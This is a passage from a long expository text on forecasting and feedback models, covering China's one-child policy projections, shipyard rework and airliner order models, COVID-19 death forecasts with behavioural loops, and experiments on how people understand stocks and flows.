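Some scholars think the leaders had largely made up their minds already. Whyte, Wang and Cai write that the leaders were considering a one-child policy in 1978, before Song's reports reached them, and that Chen Muhua, the official in charge of birth planning, played a critical part in pushing for it. The number of women sterilised rose from 2.5 million to 5.3 million in 1979, before the Party formally announced the policy. In *Modifying China's One-Child Policy*, Whyte calls Song's projections "the rationale the CCP leaders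 were looking for". Olsder, too, believes China would have adopted some kind of population policy without his conversations with Song, though perhaps a little later.

Whyte, Wang and Cai disagree with Greenhalgh less than it seems. They rely on her book for much of their account, and she doesn't claim that Song invented the wish to limit births. The dates make it very unlikely that he started the drive for a stricter policy. But he could still have affected how strict it became, particularly whether almost everyone would be limited to one child when there were also proposals to allow two. Whyte, Wang and Cai say the record of how the leaders decided is still unclear. Without fuller records of the meetings of 1978 to 1980, the most anyone can say with confidence is that the projections made the harshest option easier to defend.

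### How many births the policy prevented

The Chinese government has claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai traced the figure to a study from the late 1990s, which extended the straight-line trend in birth rates from 1950 to 1970 out to 1998 and counted every birth below the line as prevented, for a total of 338 million since 1970. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the policy with the births prevented in the 1970s as well. The trend line put the 1998 birth rate at 28.4 per thousand, far above the average of 22 in 16 comparison countries. Whyte, Wang and Cai call the claim "entirely bogus" and attribute most of the further decline in the birth rate after 1980 to economic development.

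Goodkind took the same 16 countries and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He calculates that China would have had 520 million more people in 2015 if its fertility had followed theirs from 1970, and he attributes 400 million of the difference to the one-child programme. A comparison with Vietnam, which had its own two-child policy, gives 360 million for all the restrictions since 1970. His totals include the children and grandchildren that people who were never born would have had, so his 400 million doesn't measure the same thing as the official figure.

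Goodkind disagrees with Whyte, Wang and Cai about how far China's economic boom would have cut births without compulsion. Whyte, Wang and Cai argue that births would have fallen faster than in the 16 countries, since China's economy grew faster than any of theirs, and they point to East Asian neighbours that reached very low fertility through growth and voluntary programmes. Goodkind compared countries at the same levels of income and found that China reached very low fertility two or three decades early. His comparison is a serious objection to crediting development with nearly all of the fall in fertility. It does not vindicate Song's projection, though, because even Goodkind thinks most mothers would have had two children after 1990 without the one-child rules, and he assumes that fertility would have drifted down to 1.5 by 2060.

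In 1980 officials reassured the public that China could change the policy if births fell too far. The government allowed all couples two children from 2016. Its planners expected a fertility rate of 1.8 births per woman, but by 2022 the rate was between 1.0 and 1.1, according to the Taipei Times (2023), and the population had begun to shrink nine years earlier than they had projected.

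## Ship construction and aircraft orders: models checked against commercial outcomes

A company that pays for a forecast of its costs or orders learns within a few years whether the forecast was right, whereas nobody in 1980 could check Song's projection of the population in 2080. Pugh-Roberts Associates, a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built two models for such companies. One supported a shipbuilder's claim against the US Navy, and the other forecast orders for airliners.

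### Work that only looks finished

Ingalls Shipbuilding, a division of Litton Industries, agreed in 1969 to build nine amphibious assault ships for the Navy and in 1970 to build 30 destroyers. Both contracts had a ceiling price. The Navy changed the designs, the work fell behind and costs rose far above the ceilings. Litton demanded compensation for the extra tasks in each design change, which it could price fairly easily, but also for the disruption those changes had caused to everything else in the yard. In 1976 Kenneth Cooper of Pugh-Roberts began building a model to estimate that disruption.

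At the centre of the model is a loop that Cooper later named the rework cycle. Workers do some tasks wrongly, and the yard counts those tasks as finished until someone finds the faults. The faulty tasks then go back into the stock of work to do, and workers get some of them wrong again. Suppose a project has 1,000 tasks and workers do 80 per cent correctly on each pass. They redo 200 tasks, then 40, then 8, and so on, so the total effort is

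$$1000\,(1+0.2+0.2^2+\dots)=\frac{1000}{0.8}=1250\ \text{tasks}$$

The delay in finding faults makes this hard to manage. In the table, the crew can do 100 tasks a month, and each faulty task comes back six months later.

| End of month | Tasks recorded as finished | Tasks actually correct | Hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600 | 480 | 120 |
| 10 | 920 | 800 | 120 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |
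| 17 | 1,000 | 976 | 24 |
| 23 | 1,000 | 995 | 5 |

*System Dynamics Modeling for Project Management* (Sterman, 1992) describes a "90% syndrome", in which people believe a project is 90 per cent complete for half the time it takes. In one example, a project appears complete after 11 months, but 120 tasks are wrong and the crew is still correcting them half a year later.

When the faults appear, managers can make matters worse by ordering overtime and hiring more staff. Tired workers make more mistakes, recruits make even more, and experienced workers have to stop work to train them. The mistakes create more rework, which leads to more overtime and hiring in a reinforcing loop. If the share of tasks done correctly falls from 80 to 70 per cent, a project of 1,000 tasks needs about 1,429 attempts instead of 1,250.

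### What would have happened without the changes

To estimate the cost of disruption caused by a customer's changes, modellers first calibrate the model until it reproduces the project's actual cost. Johnstone (2025) lists this step as part of the method in *Terminal Descent*, a Lockheed Martin presentation. Modellers then remove the customer's changes and run the model again. The difference in cost between the two runs is the amount charged for the disruption. The System Dynamics Society's *Litton Wins $500M Settlement in Shipbuilding Project Dispute* calls this "but for" comparison the gold standard for complex contract disputes.

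The yard's records can test only the first run. Suppose the customer adds 100 tasks to the project above, and in the rush the share done correctly falls to 75 per cent. The yard records 1,100 ÷ 0.75, or 1,467, task-efforts. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 80 per cent, the change added 217 task-efforts, more than double the 100 tasks the customer added. The records fit another account just as well, in which the yard could not find enough skilled workers and the share would have dropped to 77 per cent anyway. The project would then have needed 1,299 task-efforts without the change, so the customer is responsible for only 168.

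The Navy made an argument of this kind. Ingalls had planned to build the ships in a new yard using modern assembly-line methods. The Navy said that the yard never reached the expected efficiency and that Ingalls could not hire enough skilled workers.

A rival study of the same destroyers, *Estimation and Analysis of Navy Shipbuilding Program Disruption Costs* (Hammon and Graham, 1980), gives some independent evidence. It used 56 yearly observations of 26 ships to estimate statistically, without a feedback model, how labour hours varied with design changes, workforce size and other factors. Each hour of work on a design change came with about 1.5 hours of disruption. The figure was 0.4 hours when the workforce was 10 per cent smaller than average and 2.6 hours when it was 10 per cent larger. Each destroyer also took more hours when the workforce on the assault ships was bigger.

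These results support Cooper's basic idea that a change costs more than the work it specifies, and that the extra depends on the state of the yard. But the records could not be used to measure some particular links in the loop. Overtime, staff turnover and the share of fully trained workers all moved with the size of the workforce, so Hammon and Graham could not separate their effects. A model that gives each its own effect on mistakes must take its numbers partly from other sources, such as managers' judgement. Hammon and Graham worked for the Navy's research centre, so neither estimate came from a neutral party.

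### What the Navy's payment proves

In June 1978 the Navy agreed to pay $447 million. Cooper (1980), in *Naval Ship Production*, describes this as the settlement of a $500 million claim and says the model was the basis for at least $200–300 million of it.

Stolarow (1978), in *The Secretary of the Navy's Proposal To Use Public Law 85-804*, told Congress on behalf of the General Accounting Office that Litton's claim had reached $1,088 million and that the Navy's claims team had valued it at $312 million. Only $265 million of the $447 million settlement was for the claim. The other $182 million was relief under a law that lets the government amend contracts for national defence, whether or not it owes the money. Cooper's $500 million may refer to the part of the claim that rested on the model, but $447 million is still the wrong figure to compare it with.

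The Navy had already paid $47 million towards the claim. Adding that to the $265 million gives $312 million, which equals the claims team's valuation. The team may have set its figure that high because of the model, or it may have reached the figure by its own methods. Stolarow does not mention the model in his prepared statement.

The Navy also had strong reasons to settle that were unrelated to anyone's calculations. Litton had threatened in 1976 to stop work on the assault ships, and a court had ordered it to continue. Accountants hired by the Navy expected Litton to run out of cash by the summer of 1980. Stolarow thought nobody could accurately divide the blame for the extra costs, which forced the two sides into a "somewhat arbitrary settlement". No judge ruled on the model, so the payment shows that the model was useful in a negotiation but is little evidence that its estimate of the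 disruption was right.

Unlike the cost of the disruption, the cost of finishing the ships eventually became known. GAO's *The 1978 Navy Shipbuilding Claims Settlement At Litton/Ingalls Shipbuilding* (1984) put it at $227 million below the estimate used in the settlement. That estimate, which Stolarow attributes mainly to government auditors and the Navy's shipbuilding supervisor, was only 5 per cent too high. But on 35 warships, the difference equalled half the settlement, and Litton avoided most of the $200 million loss it had agreed to bear.

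Ingalls's later use of the model is better evidence for it than the money. Cooper reports that the yard extended the model to help with bidding, hiring, scheduling and cost forecasts. According to the System Dynamics Society, Litton remained a client for two decades, and all of that work was for running projects rather than pursuing claims. A shipbuilder can check forecasts of labour hours against its payroll, and would have had little reason to keep paying for forecasts that were usually wrong. But this evidence is indirect, and it comes from the modeller and his professional society.

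### A peak in aircraft orders

The airliner model offers a more direct test because it produced a forecast. *System Dynamics In Business Forecasting* (Lyneis, 1998) describes the work, which began in 1987 for an aircraft manufacturer. Orders had risen and fallen in large cycles since at least 1970 and were high again. The manufacturer wanted to know whether orders were about to peak, whether to build more capacity and when to launch its next family of aircraft.

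In the model, growing demand for travel leads airlines to order aircraft. When the aircraft arrive years later, they raise the airlines' fixed costs, so fares go up, demand weakens and orders fall. This balancing loop has a delay of three to five years, and several reinforcing loops make its swings larger. The most important involves the wait for delivery. An airline that needs ten more aircraft a year and waits two years for delivery keeps 20 on order. If the wait lengthens to three years, it needs 30 on order, so it orders 20 that year instead of ten. The extra orders lengthen the wait further. When the wait shortens again, the airline can skip a year's orders even though it has as many passengers as before. Some airlines also ordered from two manufacturers, intending to cancel or postpone whichever order was slower. Players of the beer game have similar problems with much simpler goods.

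The model's first runs indicated that aircraft orders had reached their peak, but the manufacturer's orders were still increasing. Its sales staff helped the modellers find out why. Leasing companies, which had previously financed aircraft that airlines ordered, had begun ordering large numbers for themselves. The modellers added leasing companies to the model, using the client's best estimates of how much of the market these companies wanted and how quickly airlines would take their orders into account. The revised model put the peak around 1989 and showed a steep fall afterwards.

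The industry did over-order, as the model had projected. The trade publication FlightGlobal later recalled that the backlog had passed 3,500 aircraft just before the downturn, that airlines had placed many of the orders almost speculatively, and that manufacturers were left with large numbers of aircraft nobody wanted. Lyneis says his client had by then abandoned its plans for significant extra capacity, because every plausible assumption about the leasing companies produced heavy over-ordering in the model. The client could make that decision without an exact forecast of the peak.

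This forecast succeeded, but it was a modest test of forecasting. The modellers made it in 1987–88, only one or two years before the peak, and in an industry with regular cycles, anyone could have predicted that high orders would eventually fall. Predicting when they would fall was harder, and the model's first estimate was too early. Lyneis compares the forecast with actual orders in a graph but gives no measure of its error.

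He also gives no rival forecast for airliners. His comparison with a statistical method covers North American helicopter sales, where a regression on economic growth and oil prices explained 40 per cent of the variation and a feedback model explained 84 per cent. Both figures measure fit to past sales, and the regression was a weak benchmark because it used two outside influences and ignored earlier sales. A fair test would have given both methods the same history and scored their forecasts for later years.

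Lyneis tested which parts of the airliner model affected its forecast. Assuming steady economic growth or falling oil prices hardly changed the forecast, but holding the wait for deliveries at its 1987 level or removing the leasing companies made it miss the peak and the trough badly. He concludes that the industry's own behaviour drives its cycles. The runs establish this about the model. FlightGlobal blames the damage on a sudden stop in economic growth. Because the economy slowed just as the over-ordering ended, one downturn cannot show how much each contributed.

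### Who checks a consultant's model

In *The Validation of Commercial System Dynamics Models*, Coyle and Exelby, both connected with a British consulting firm, define validation as building enough confidence in a model to "risk using it as the basis for practical advice to a fee-paying client". The client is the final judge, because he knows the business and will bear the losses if the advice is bad. The aircraft case shows the value of having the client judge the model, since no test of the equations would have revealed what the leasing companies were doing.

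Clients usually cannot check a model's equations themselves, so they must take much on trust. Some hire a second consultant to review the first one's model, and Coyle and Exelby had done several such reviews. They thought the criteria in the academic literature were too general for commercial work. Their firm used its own list of 75 tests, which were more specific, and kept the details confidential because they were commercially valuable. They compare following these tests to following accepted medical practice. A consultant who has done so has a defence if a client sues, just as a surgeon does if a patient dies.

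That gives consultants more reason to be careful than academics, who risk only their reputations, but it doesn't give them a reason to check their forecasts afterwards. The process that Coyle and Exelby describe ends when the consultant presents the results to a satisfied client who is willing to pay. It doesn't include going back a few years later to compare the forecast with events.

### The forecasts nobody hears about

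Cooper led the work he described, and Lyneis was a senior vice president of the firm whose forecast he praised. Both knew their models better than any outsider could, but both had a commercial interest in the models' reputation. Selective publication is a more serious problem, because readers see only the cases that consultants choose to publish and clients allow them to. The System Dynamics Society lists the Litton case among its "successful applications" and has no matching list of failures. Sterman notes that many successful corporate applications are secret. Unsuccessful ones are presumably even harder to find.

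A few successes can therefore come from a method with no skill at all. Suppose a firm forecasts turning points in ten markets by guesswork and has a one in four chance of being right each time. The chance that it gets at least one right is

$$1-0.75^{10}\approx 94\%$$

and it can then publish that one. Pugh-Roberts had certainly built more than one such model. Lyneis and Glucksman (1989), in *Market Analysis and Forecasting as a Strategic Business Tool*, mention "a number of simulation models" that the firm used to forecast demand. Lyneis himself concedes that not all forecasts turn out as accurate as the one for airliners. To judge the method, one would need the whole list, with each forecast dated and stored before the outcome.

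Although it is only one case, the aircraft forecast deserves more credit than a lucky guess, because the modellers explained in advance why many of the orders would vanish, and those orders did vanish.

### Why these clients could catch mistakes

Both clients had advantages that the users of the urban and world models lacked. They routinely measured the important flows, because a shipyard has to record hours and an aircraft maker has to record orders. They had repeated cases, with 30 destroyers of one class and several cycles of aircraft orders. The models covered only one yard and one industry, and the aircraft model took economic growth as an input. The clients would also lose money if the advice was wrong.

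These conditions make errors easier to find, which matters more than getting the first version of a model right. The aircraft model's first forecast was wrong, but the modellers could see the error from the client's order book in time to fix the model before the client decided about capacity. World3's users have waited fifty years for a comparable check. An AI that orders parts for a factory would get such corrections constantly, while one that advises a government on housing might get none for a decade.

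Even in a shipyard, an AI's developers would face the difficulty in Litton's claim. The effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and the records show only what happened. An AI rewarded for accurate forecasts of labour hours might still not know how many of those hours its own decisions had caused. To teach it that, developers would need many similar projects in which the decisions differed, preferably because someone had varied them on purpose.

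## COVID-19 forecasts and the public's response to risk

Unlike the airliner case, the COVID-19 pandemic left a full list of forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened a forecast hub, where research groups, companies and individuals submitted weekly predictions of deaths in each state. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

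Almost none of these models computed how people would respond to the deaths they predicted. The rest left behaviour out or treated it as an external input, as Song's team had done with fertility. Researchers have since tested whether adding the response as a feedback loop improves forecasts.

### The standard model and its single peak

The standard epidemic model divides a population into four stocks: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered. If $S$, $E$, $I$ and $R$ are their shares of the population, then

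$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta SI,\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=\beta SI-\sigma E,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\sigma E-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I$$

People move from susceptible to exposed at rate $\beta SI$, from exposed to infectious at rate $\sigma E$, and from infectious to recovered at rate $\gamma I$. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. People stay infectious for $1/\gamma$ days on average, so each early case infects $R_0=\beta/\gamma$ others, which is called the basic reproduction number.

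Because $\beta$ is constant, infections keep rising until $S$ falls to $1/R_0$. If $R_0$ is 3, two-thirds of the population must catch the disease before infections start to fall, so the epidemic has one very large peak.

American deaths in 2020 looked different. They rose, levelled off or fell slowly while most people were still susceptible, and then rose again.

### Adding caution to the model

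Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, added a balancing loop. Rising deaths make people cautious, they meet fewer others, and deaths fall. Caution then fades and contacts recover. In the equations, the flow of new infections becomes

$$\frac{\beta SI}{1+(\delta/\delta_c)^k}$$

where $\delta$ is the current death rate, $\delta_c$ is the death rate at which people's caution halves transmission, and $k$ sets how sharply they react.

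Growth now stops when caution has reduced the number each case infects to one. While almost everyone is still susceptible, that happens when $1+(\delta/\delta_c)^k=R_0$, so deaths settle at about

$$\delta\approx\delta_c\,(R_0-1)^{1/k}$$

In a population of 10 million with $R_0=3$, $k=2$ and $\delta_c$ equal to 50 deaths a day, deaths level off at about 71 a day. If 1 per cent of infections are fatal, there are about 7,100 infections a day. After 100 days, only 7 per cent of people have been infected and deaths have fallen only to 67 a day, so the plateau is due almost entirely to behaviour rather than immunity.

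With a delay, infections rise and fall in waves instead of levelling off. Suppose that each case would infect three others in the following week, and that contacts fall to half their normal level when weekly deaths reach 10 and to a third when they reach 20. One infection in 100 is fatal, and the population is again 10 million. The table shows new infections per week.

| Week | No response | Response, deaths in the week of infection | Response, deaths two weeks after infection |
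|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 900 | 643 | 900 |
| 4 | 8,090 | 1,620 | 5,664 |
| 6 | 72,100 | 1,949 | 7,767 |
| 8 | 596,000 | 1,994 | 1,055 |
| 10 | 2,734,000 | 1,999 | 241 |
| 12 | 1,195,000 | 2,000 | 775 |
| 14 | 54,300 | 2,000 | 4,159 |
| 16 | 1,750 | 2,000 | 7,338 |
| 18 | 56 | 2,000 | 1,594 |
| 20 | 2 | 2,000 | 327 |

The calculation for the first column, where 94 per cent of the population ends up infected, includes immunity and the effect of being exposed to several cases at once. Immunity is left out of the other two columns because fewer than 1 per cent of the population catches the disease in 20 weeks.

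In the last column, infections pass the plateau level of 2,000 in week 3, when only three people die and contacts have hardly changed. Weekly deaths don't reach 20 until week 5, when there are almost 9,000 new infections. Near the plateau, the public behaves like the bather in the shower, correcting two-thirds of the gap each week although each correction takes three weeks to have its effect. With that delay, correcting more than about 62 per cent of the gap each week produces swings that never die out. Weitz and colleagues found the same tendency in their full model, where longer hospital stays before death made the waves bigger.

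Their simple loop implies that people keep reducing their contacts until deaths peak, but Google's mobility data showed that in most of the 17 states examined, people had begun to move around more before then. Weitz and colleagues could reproduce this by adding fatigue, along with lasting habits such as mask wearing that made each contact less risky. Rahmandad, Lim and Sterman also estimated fatigue in a 2021 study of 92 nations. Fatigue is a plausible addition, but each new mechanism gives a modeller another way to fit the same curve.

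### What went with accuracy at the hub

*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared 490,210 of the hub's death forecasts. The forecasts came from 61 models, covered 57 places including the whole country, and were made between April 2020 and March 2021 for 1 to 20 weeks ahead. The benchmark was a forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level.

Curve fitting, machine learning and combinations of models beat most models built from epidemic stocks and flows up to four or five weeks ahead, but did worse than them at longer horizons. The stock-and-flow models whose builders reset the stocks before each forecast did best on average at both short and long horizons. For example, if a model has drifted to 5,000 infectious people when recent deaths imply 8,000, resetting changes the number to 8,000 so that the forecast doesn't start from an old error.

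These are averages over teams that differed in many ways, and Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge that resetting may partly reflect more sophisticated modelling. The comparison also could not test the behavioural loop, because Rahmandad and colleagues could confirm it in only one of the hub's models. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, built its model so that restrictions began whenever predicted deaths passed 8 per million people a day. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* likewise counts only one death-forecasting model that explicitly assumed policy would respond to a worsening epidemic.

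### Switching the loop off

Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a deliberately simple model of their own, called SEIRb. It has the four standard stocks and this transmission rate:

$$\beta(t)=\beta_0\,w(t)\,\frac{1}{(1+\alpha F(t))^{c}}$$

Here $w$ is the effect of the weather, $F$ is the perceived risk of death, and $\alpha$ and $c$ set the strength and shape of people's response to that risk. Perceived risk follows the actual death rate with a lag. The lag can be shorter when deaths are rising than when they are falling, since people may take precautions faster than they drop them.

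The team fitted the model separately to each of 53 states and territories on 46 successive Sundays, using only data available up to the day before, and forecast the next 20 weeks each time. It then repeated the exercise with one feature removed.

Removing the loop reduced the model's accuracy the most. The full model beat the median of all the forecasts, but without the loop it did worse than the median and most individual models. With the loop, it ranked in the top ten at short horizons and second beyond five weeks. Resetting the stocks helped for about eight weeks, and the weather mattered more at long horizons.

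This is stronger evidence than the comparison between teams, because only the loop changed. But the version without the loop was easy to beat, since it assumed that people's behaviour stayed constant through a year in which governments closed schools and people stayed at home. Its failure shows that a forecaster must allow for changes in how much contact people have, but not that a loop inside the model has to produce those changes.

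*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compares three models' forecasts of deaths up to four weeks ahead during the first wave in nine places, from London to Jakarta. One model estimated contact between people from Google's movement data and assumed that the latest level would continue. The other two calculated how people would respond to deaths. One of these moved people into a separate stock of cautious people, and the other used a formula to reduce transmission directly.

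| Model | Typical error (no-change forecast = 1) | Share of forecasts better than no change |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with a stock of cautious people | 0.64 | nearly 70% |
| Movement data | 0.67 | 60% |
| Loop with a formula | 0.83 | 58% |

One feedback loop did about as well as detailed data on people's movements, and the other did clearly worse. The movement data were a handicap in Bogotá, where people stayed at home in March 2020, well before the local epidemic had grown. The model that used them did worse there than assuming no change. In Rio de Janeiro, the loop with a formula did worse than assuming no change. The movement data could describe only the present, so the loop should have a bigger advantage over longer horizons, but Gozzi and colleagues did not look at forecasts beyond four weeks.

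More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) let the share of people keeping their distance rise or fall according to how much they benefited from doing so. In Texas, California, Colorado and Arizona, this improved short- and medium-range forecasts over the same model without the behavioural response, which was again a weak baseline.

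### Forecasts that did well without a loop

Predicting no change in deaths beat many of the models at the hub. Rahmandad and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop between deaths and public caution. If each case infects more than one other person, deaths rise until people become cautious. If each infects fewer than one, people relax until infections grow again. This pushes the number of people each case infects towards one, a tendency for which they cite the 92-nation study, and at one, deaths stay level. A forecaster who repeats last week's figure therefore benefits from the public's response without having to model it.

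Combining forecasts worked better still. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on forecasts one to four weeks ahead between April 2020 and October 2021. The hub's combined forecast had 39 per cent less error than the no-change forecast, and no single model matched it overall. The best individual models included both mechanistic models and models that mostly fitted trends. Seven of the 28 assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

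SEIRb beat a combined forecast in the comparison by Rahmandad and colleagues, but it had an unfair advantage. The combined forecast used predictions made before anyone knew what would happen. The SEIRb team fitted each forecast only to earlier data, but it built the model afterwards, when it already knew that the epidemic had come in waves. Rahmandad and colleagues admit that hindsight probably helped.

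European forecasts give less reason to prefer any one kind of model. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* covers 181,851 predictions from 47 models between March 2021 and March 2023. Raw scores differed between kinds of model, but the differences nearly vanished after adjusting for each forecast's difficulty. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, used part of the same collection and found that the number of models in a combination mattered, especially up to about four. Mixing mechanistic with statistical models brought no clear gain.

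The European result weakens any general claim that models with causal structure forecast better. It does not contradict the American result for long horizons, because the European hub collected forecasts for only one to four weeks ahead, and the ranking in the American data reversed just beyond four weeks.

### Different loops, the same deaths

Much of the support for behavioural loops comes from fitting models to data after the event. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models that include a behavioural response. Of the studies reviewed, 68 per cent fitted their model to data, but only 25 per cent compared a forecast with what happened.

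*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) fitted the standard model and three versions with a behavioral feedback loop to deaths in the first wave in 19 American states and Washington, DC. Each version with a loop fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places, mainly because it could reproduce the slow decline after the peak. The standard model gave a lower $R_0$ everywhere, typically by 1.26, yet predicted that more people would eventually be infected. Because it used one constant transmission rate for the whole curve, it underestimated how fast the virus spread among people who were not yet cautious.

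Pant and colleagues left out places where deaths were still rising or had levelled off near their peak, because they could not reliably fit a single wave there. The test therefore excluded plateaus and second waves, the patterns that most clearly distinguish a model with the loop from the standard model.

Two models with a behavioural response can fit the data equally well and still give very different estimates of how contagious the disease is. For Santiago de Chile, Gozzi and colleagues' model with movement data gave an $R_0$ of 4.20, and the one with a stock of cautious people gave 1.87, with almost the same error. In the standard model, an epidemic stops growing once a share $1-1/R_0$ of the population is immune, which is 76 per cent for the first estimate and 47 per cent for the second. A health ministry planning vaccinations would need to know which estimate was right, and could not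 determine that from the death curve.

Hong and colleagues found a similar problem in six simulated epidemics whose true settings they knew. In two of them, the forecasts followed the epidemic closely even though the estimated incentives behind people's behaviour were far from the true ones. As with Barlas's permanent-immunity model, a good forecast could not show that the model had the causes right.

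### New variants and vaccines

A model of the feedback between deaths and public caution cannot predict a new variant or a vaccine, so Rahmandad and colleagues ended their comparison in March 2021, before mass vaccination and the Delta variant changed the course of deaths. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that Australia's combined forecasts performed worst in the wave caused by the first Omicron variant. *A follow up report validating long term predictions of the COVID-19 epidemic* (Bowie and Friston, 2024) describes a British model that continually adjusted for changes in social distancing and vaccine coverage. Its year-ahead forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions were still 20 per cent too low, plausibly because the virus had become more transmissible and less severe.

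A change of this kind can also alter how the loop behaves. Suppose a vaccine prevents nine deaths in ten but no infections, and people go on reacting to deaths as before. The plateau of 71 deaths a day now means 71,000 infections a day instead of 7,100. At that rate about 7 per cent of the population catches the disease every ten days, so immunity soon ends the plateau. A modeller who had estimated the public's response perfectly in 2020 would still get 2021 wrong unless they noticed what had changed outside the loop.

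### How far ahead the loop helps

The table of weekly infections shows why a forecast's accuracy depends on its horizon. Suppose a forecaster in week 4 of the last column knows about every infection so far and assumes that infections will keep growing at the latest rate. Her forecasts of deaths for weeks 5 and 6 are exactly right, because the people who will die then are already infected. But she predicts about 300 deaths for week 8, when 78 people die, and about 1,600 for week 10, when about 10 die.

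The loop therefore adds little until the forecast extends beyond the delay between infection and death. Past that point, deaths depend on infections that have not happened yet, which depend in turn on how people respond in the meantime. The reversal at four to five weeks in the American data is consistent with this. *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA*, which presents a machine-learning method for forecasts up to ten weeks ahead, makes the related point that holding people's contacts constant is roughly right for a week but not for four weeks or more.

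In the hub comparison, the best models' advantage over the no-change forecast also stopped growing beyond 12 weeks. By then, a small error in the strength or delay of the public's response has shifted the timing of the next wave. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that eight-week forecasts from international models missed the date of peak deaths by 29 days on average. In the example above, with waves 11 weeks apart, an error of that size could put a predicted peak close to the actual trough.

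The loop was also useful here because people responded strongly enough to end a wave long before immunity could, and because health departments counted deaths every week, so modellers could estimate the response separately for each state. Rahmandad and colleagues suggest that similar loops might improve forecasts of climate change and population. The responses there may be just as strong, but they take decades, and nobody has thousands of past forecasts to check them against. Even the COVID-19 record is weaker evidence than its size implies, because the states' epidemics were linked and a model that got one national wave right would score well in many states.

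Developers training an AI to forecast can choose how far ahead it must predict. Forecasting deaths two weeks ahead would mostly reward extrapolation, as would forecasting world population from 1970 to 2000. Forecasting eight to twelve weeks ahead would reward the AI for learning how people respond to danger, provided it cannot remember the outcome. That was a risk in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), which used the language model GPT-4o mini to simulate how people's contacts changed in forecasts of the autumn 2020 wave. The study withheld hospital admissions from after each forecast date, but the model's initial training data almost certainly included accounts of that wave and the lockdown that followed. Outbreaks that began after a model's training ended would make a fairer test.

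## How well people and language models understand accumulation and build feedback models

Forrester thought that people usually understand the parts of a system but misjudge how the parts behave together. Experiments at MIT suggest that many people misunderstand even a single stock with one inflow and one outflow. More recently, researchers have tested language models on similar problems and on building feedback models.

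### Water in a bath and people in a shop

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, gave graduate students at MIT's management school a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bath and asked them to draw how the amount of water in it changed. In the easier version, the tap runs 25 litres a second faster than the drain for four seconds, then 25 litres a second slower for four, and the pattern repeats. A bath that starts with 100 litres fills steadily to 200 and then drains back to 100 at the same rate. In the harder version, the inflow falls and rises in straight lines on the graph.

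| Second | Inflow minus outflow (litres per second) | Water in the bath (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 150 |
| 4 | −50 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 50 |
| 8 | +50 | 100 |

The water level peaks after two seconds, when the net inflow reaches zero. Someone who expects the water level to look like the flow will put the peak at the start, when the tap is running fastest. The problem has no feedback or delay and needs only simple arithmetic.

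Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, say that fewer than half the students answered correctly, while Sterman later gave their average score on the simplest version as 83 per cent. Both can be true, because the markers checked each drawing for several features, such as whether the water rises whenever the inflow exceeds the outflow, and a student could score well and still make a mistake. The lower figure may also refer to the harder version.

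The department store task has clearer results because each question has one right answer. A shortened version with made-up numbers shows how it works.

| Minute | People entering | People leaving | In the shop at the end of the minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 54 |
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 61 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 58 |
| 5 | 3 | 14 | 47 |
| 6 | 8 | 15 | 40 |
| 7 | 9 | 13 | 36 |

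The most people enter in minute 1 and the most leave in minute 6. The shop is fullest at the end of minute 3, because after that more people leave than enter. It is emptiest at the end, because it gains 14 people and then loses 28.

In the real task, students see the two flows as lines on a graph covering 30 minutes but do not see the number of people in the shop. Cronin and colleagues gave it to 173 students at the start of a course at MIT. All had taken calculus and 71 per cent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Almost everyone could read the graph, with 96 per cent finding when the most people entered and 95 per cent when the most left. But only 44 per cent found when the shop was fullest and 31 per cent when it was emptiest, although the markers accepted any answer within a minute of the right one. Nearly a third chose the moment when the shop was filling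 or emptying fastest (minutes 2 and 5 in the small example). Others said nobody could work out the answer from the graph.

The students were unpaid volunteers with about ten minutes to answer, so they may not have tried very hard. Cronin and colleagues tested this and other possible explanations in further experiments. Performance remained poor when they used fewer data points, replaced the graph with bars, a table or text, allowed more time, offered small rewards or let people learn from their mistakes.

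They concluded that many people rely on a shortcut, the "correlation heuristic", and assume that a stock has the same shape as its flows. It works in one common case. If the net flow grows exponentially at a rate $g$, the stock it feeds ends up growing at the same rate, because

$$\int e^{gt}\,dt = \frac{e^{gt}}{g} + \text{constant}$$

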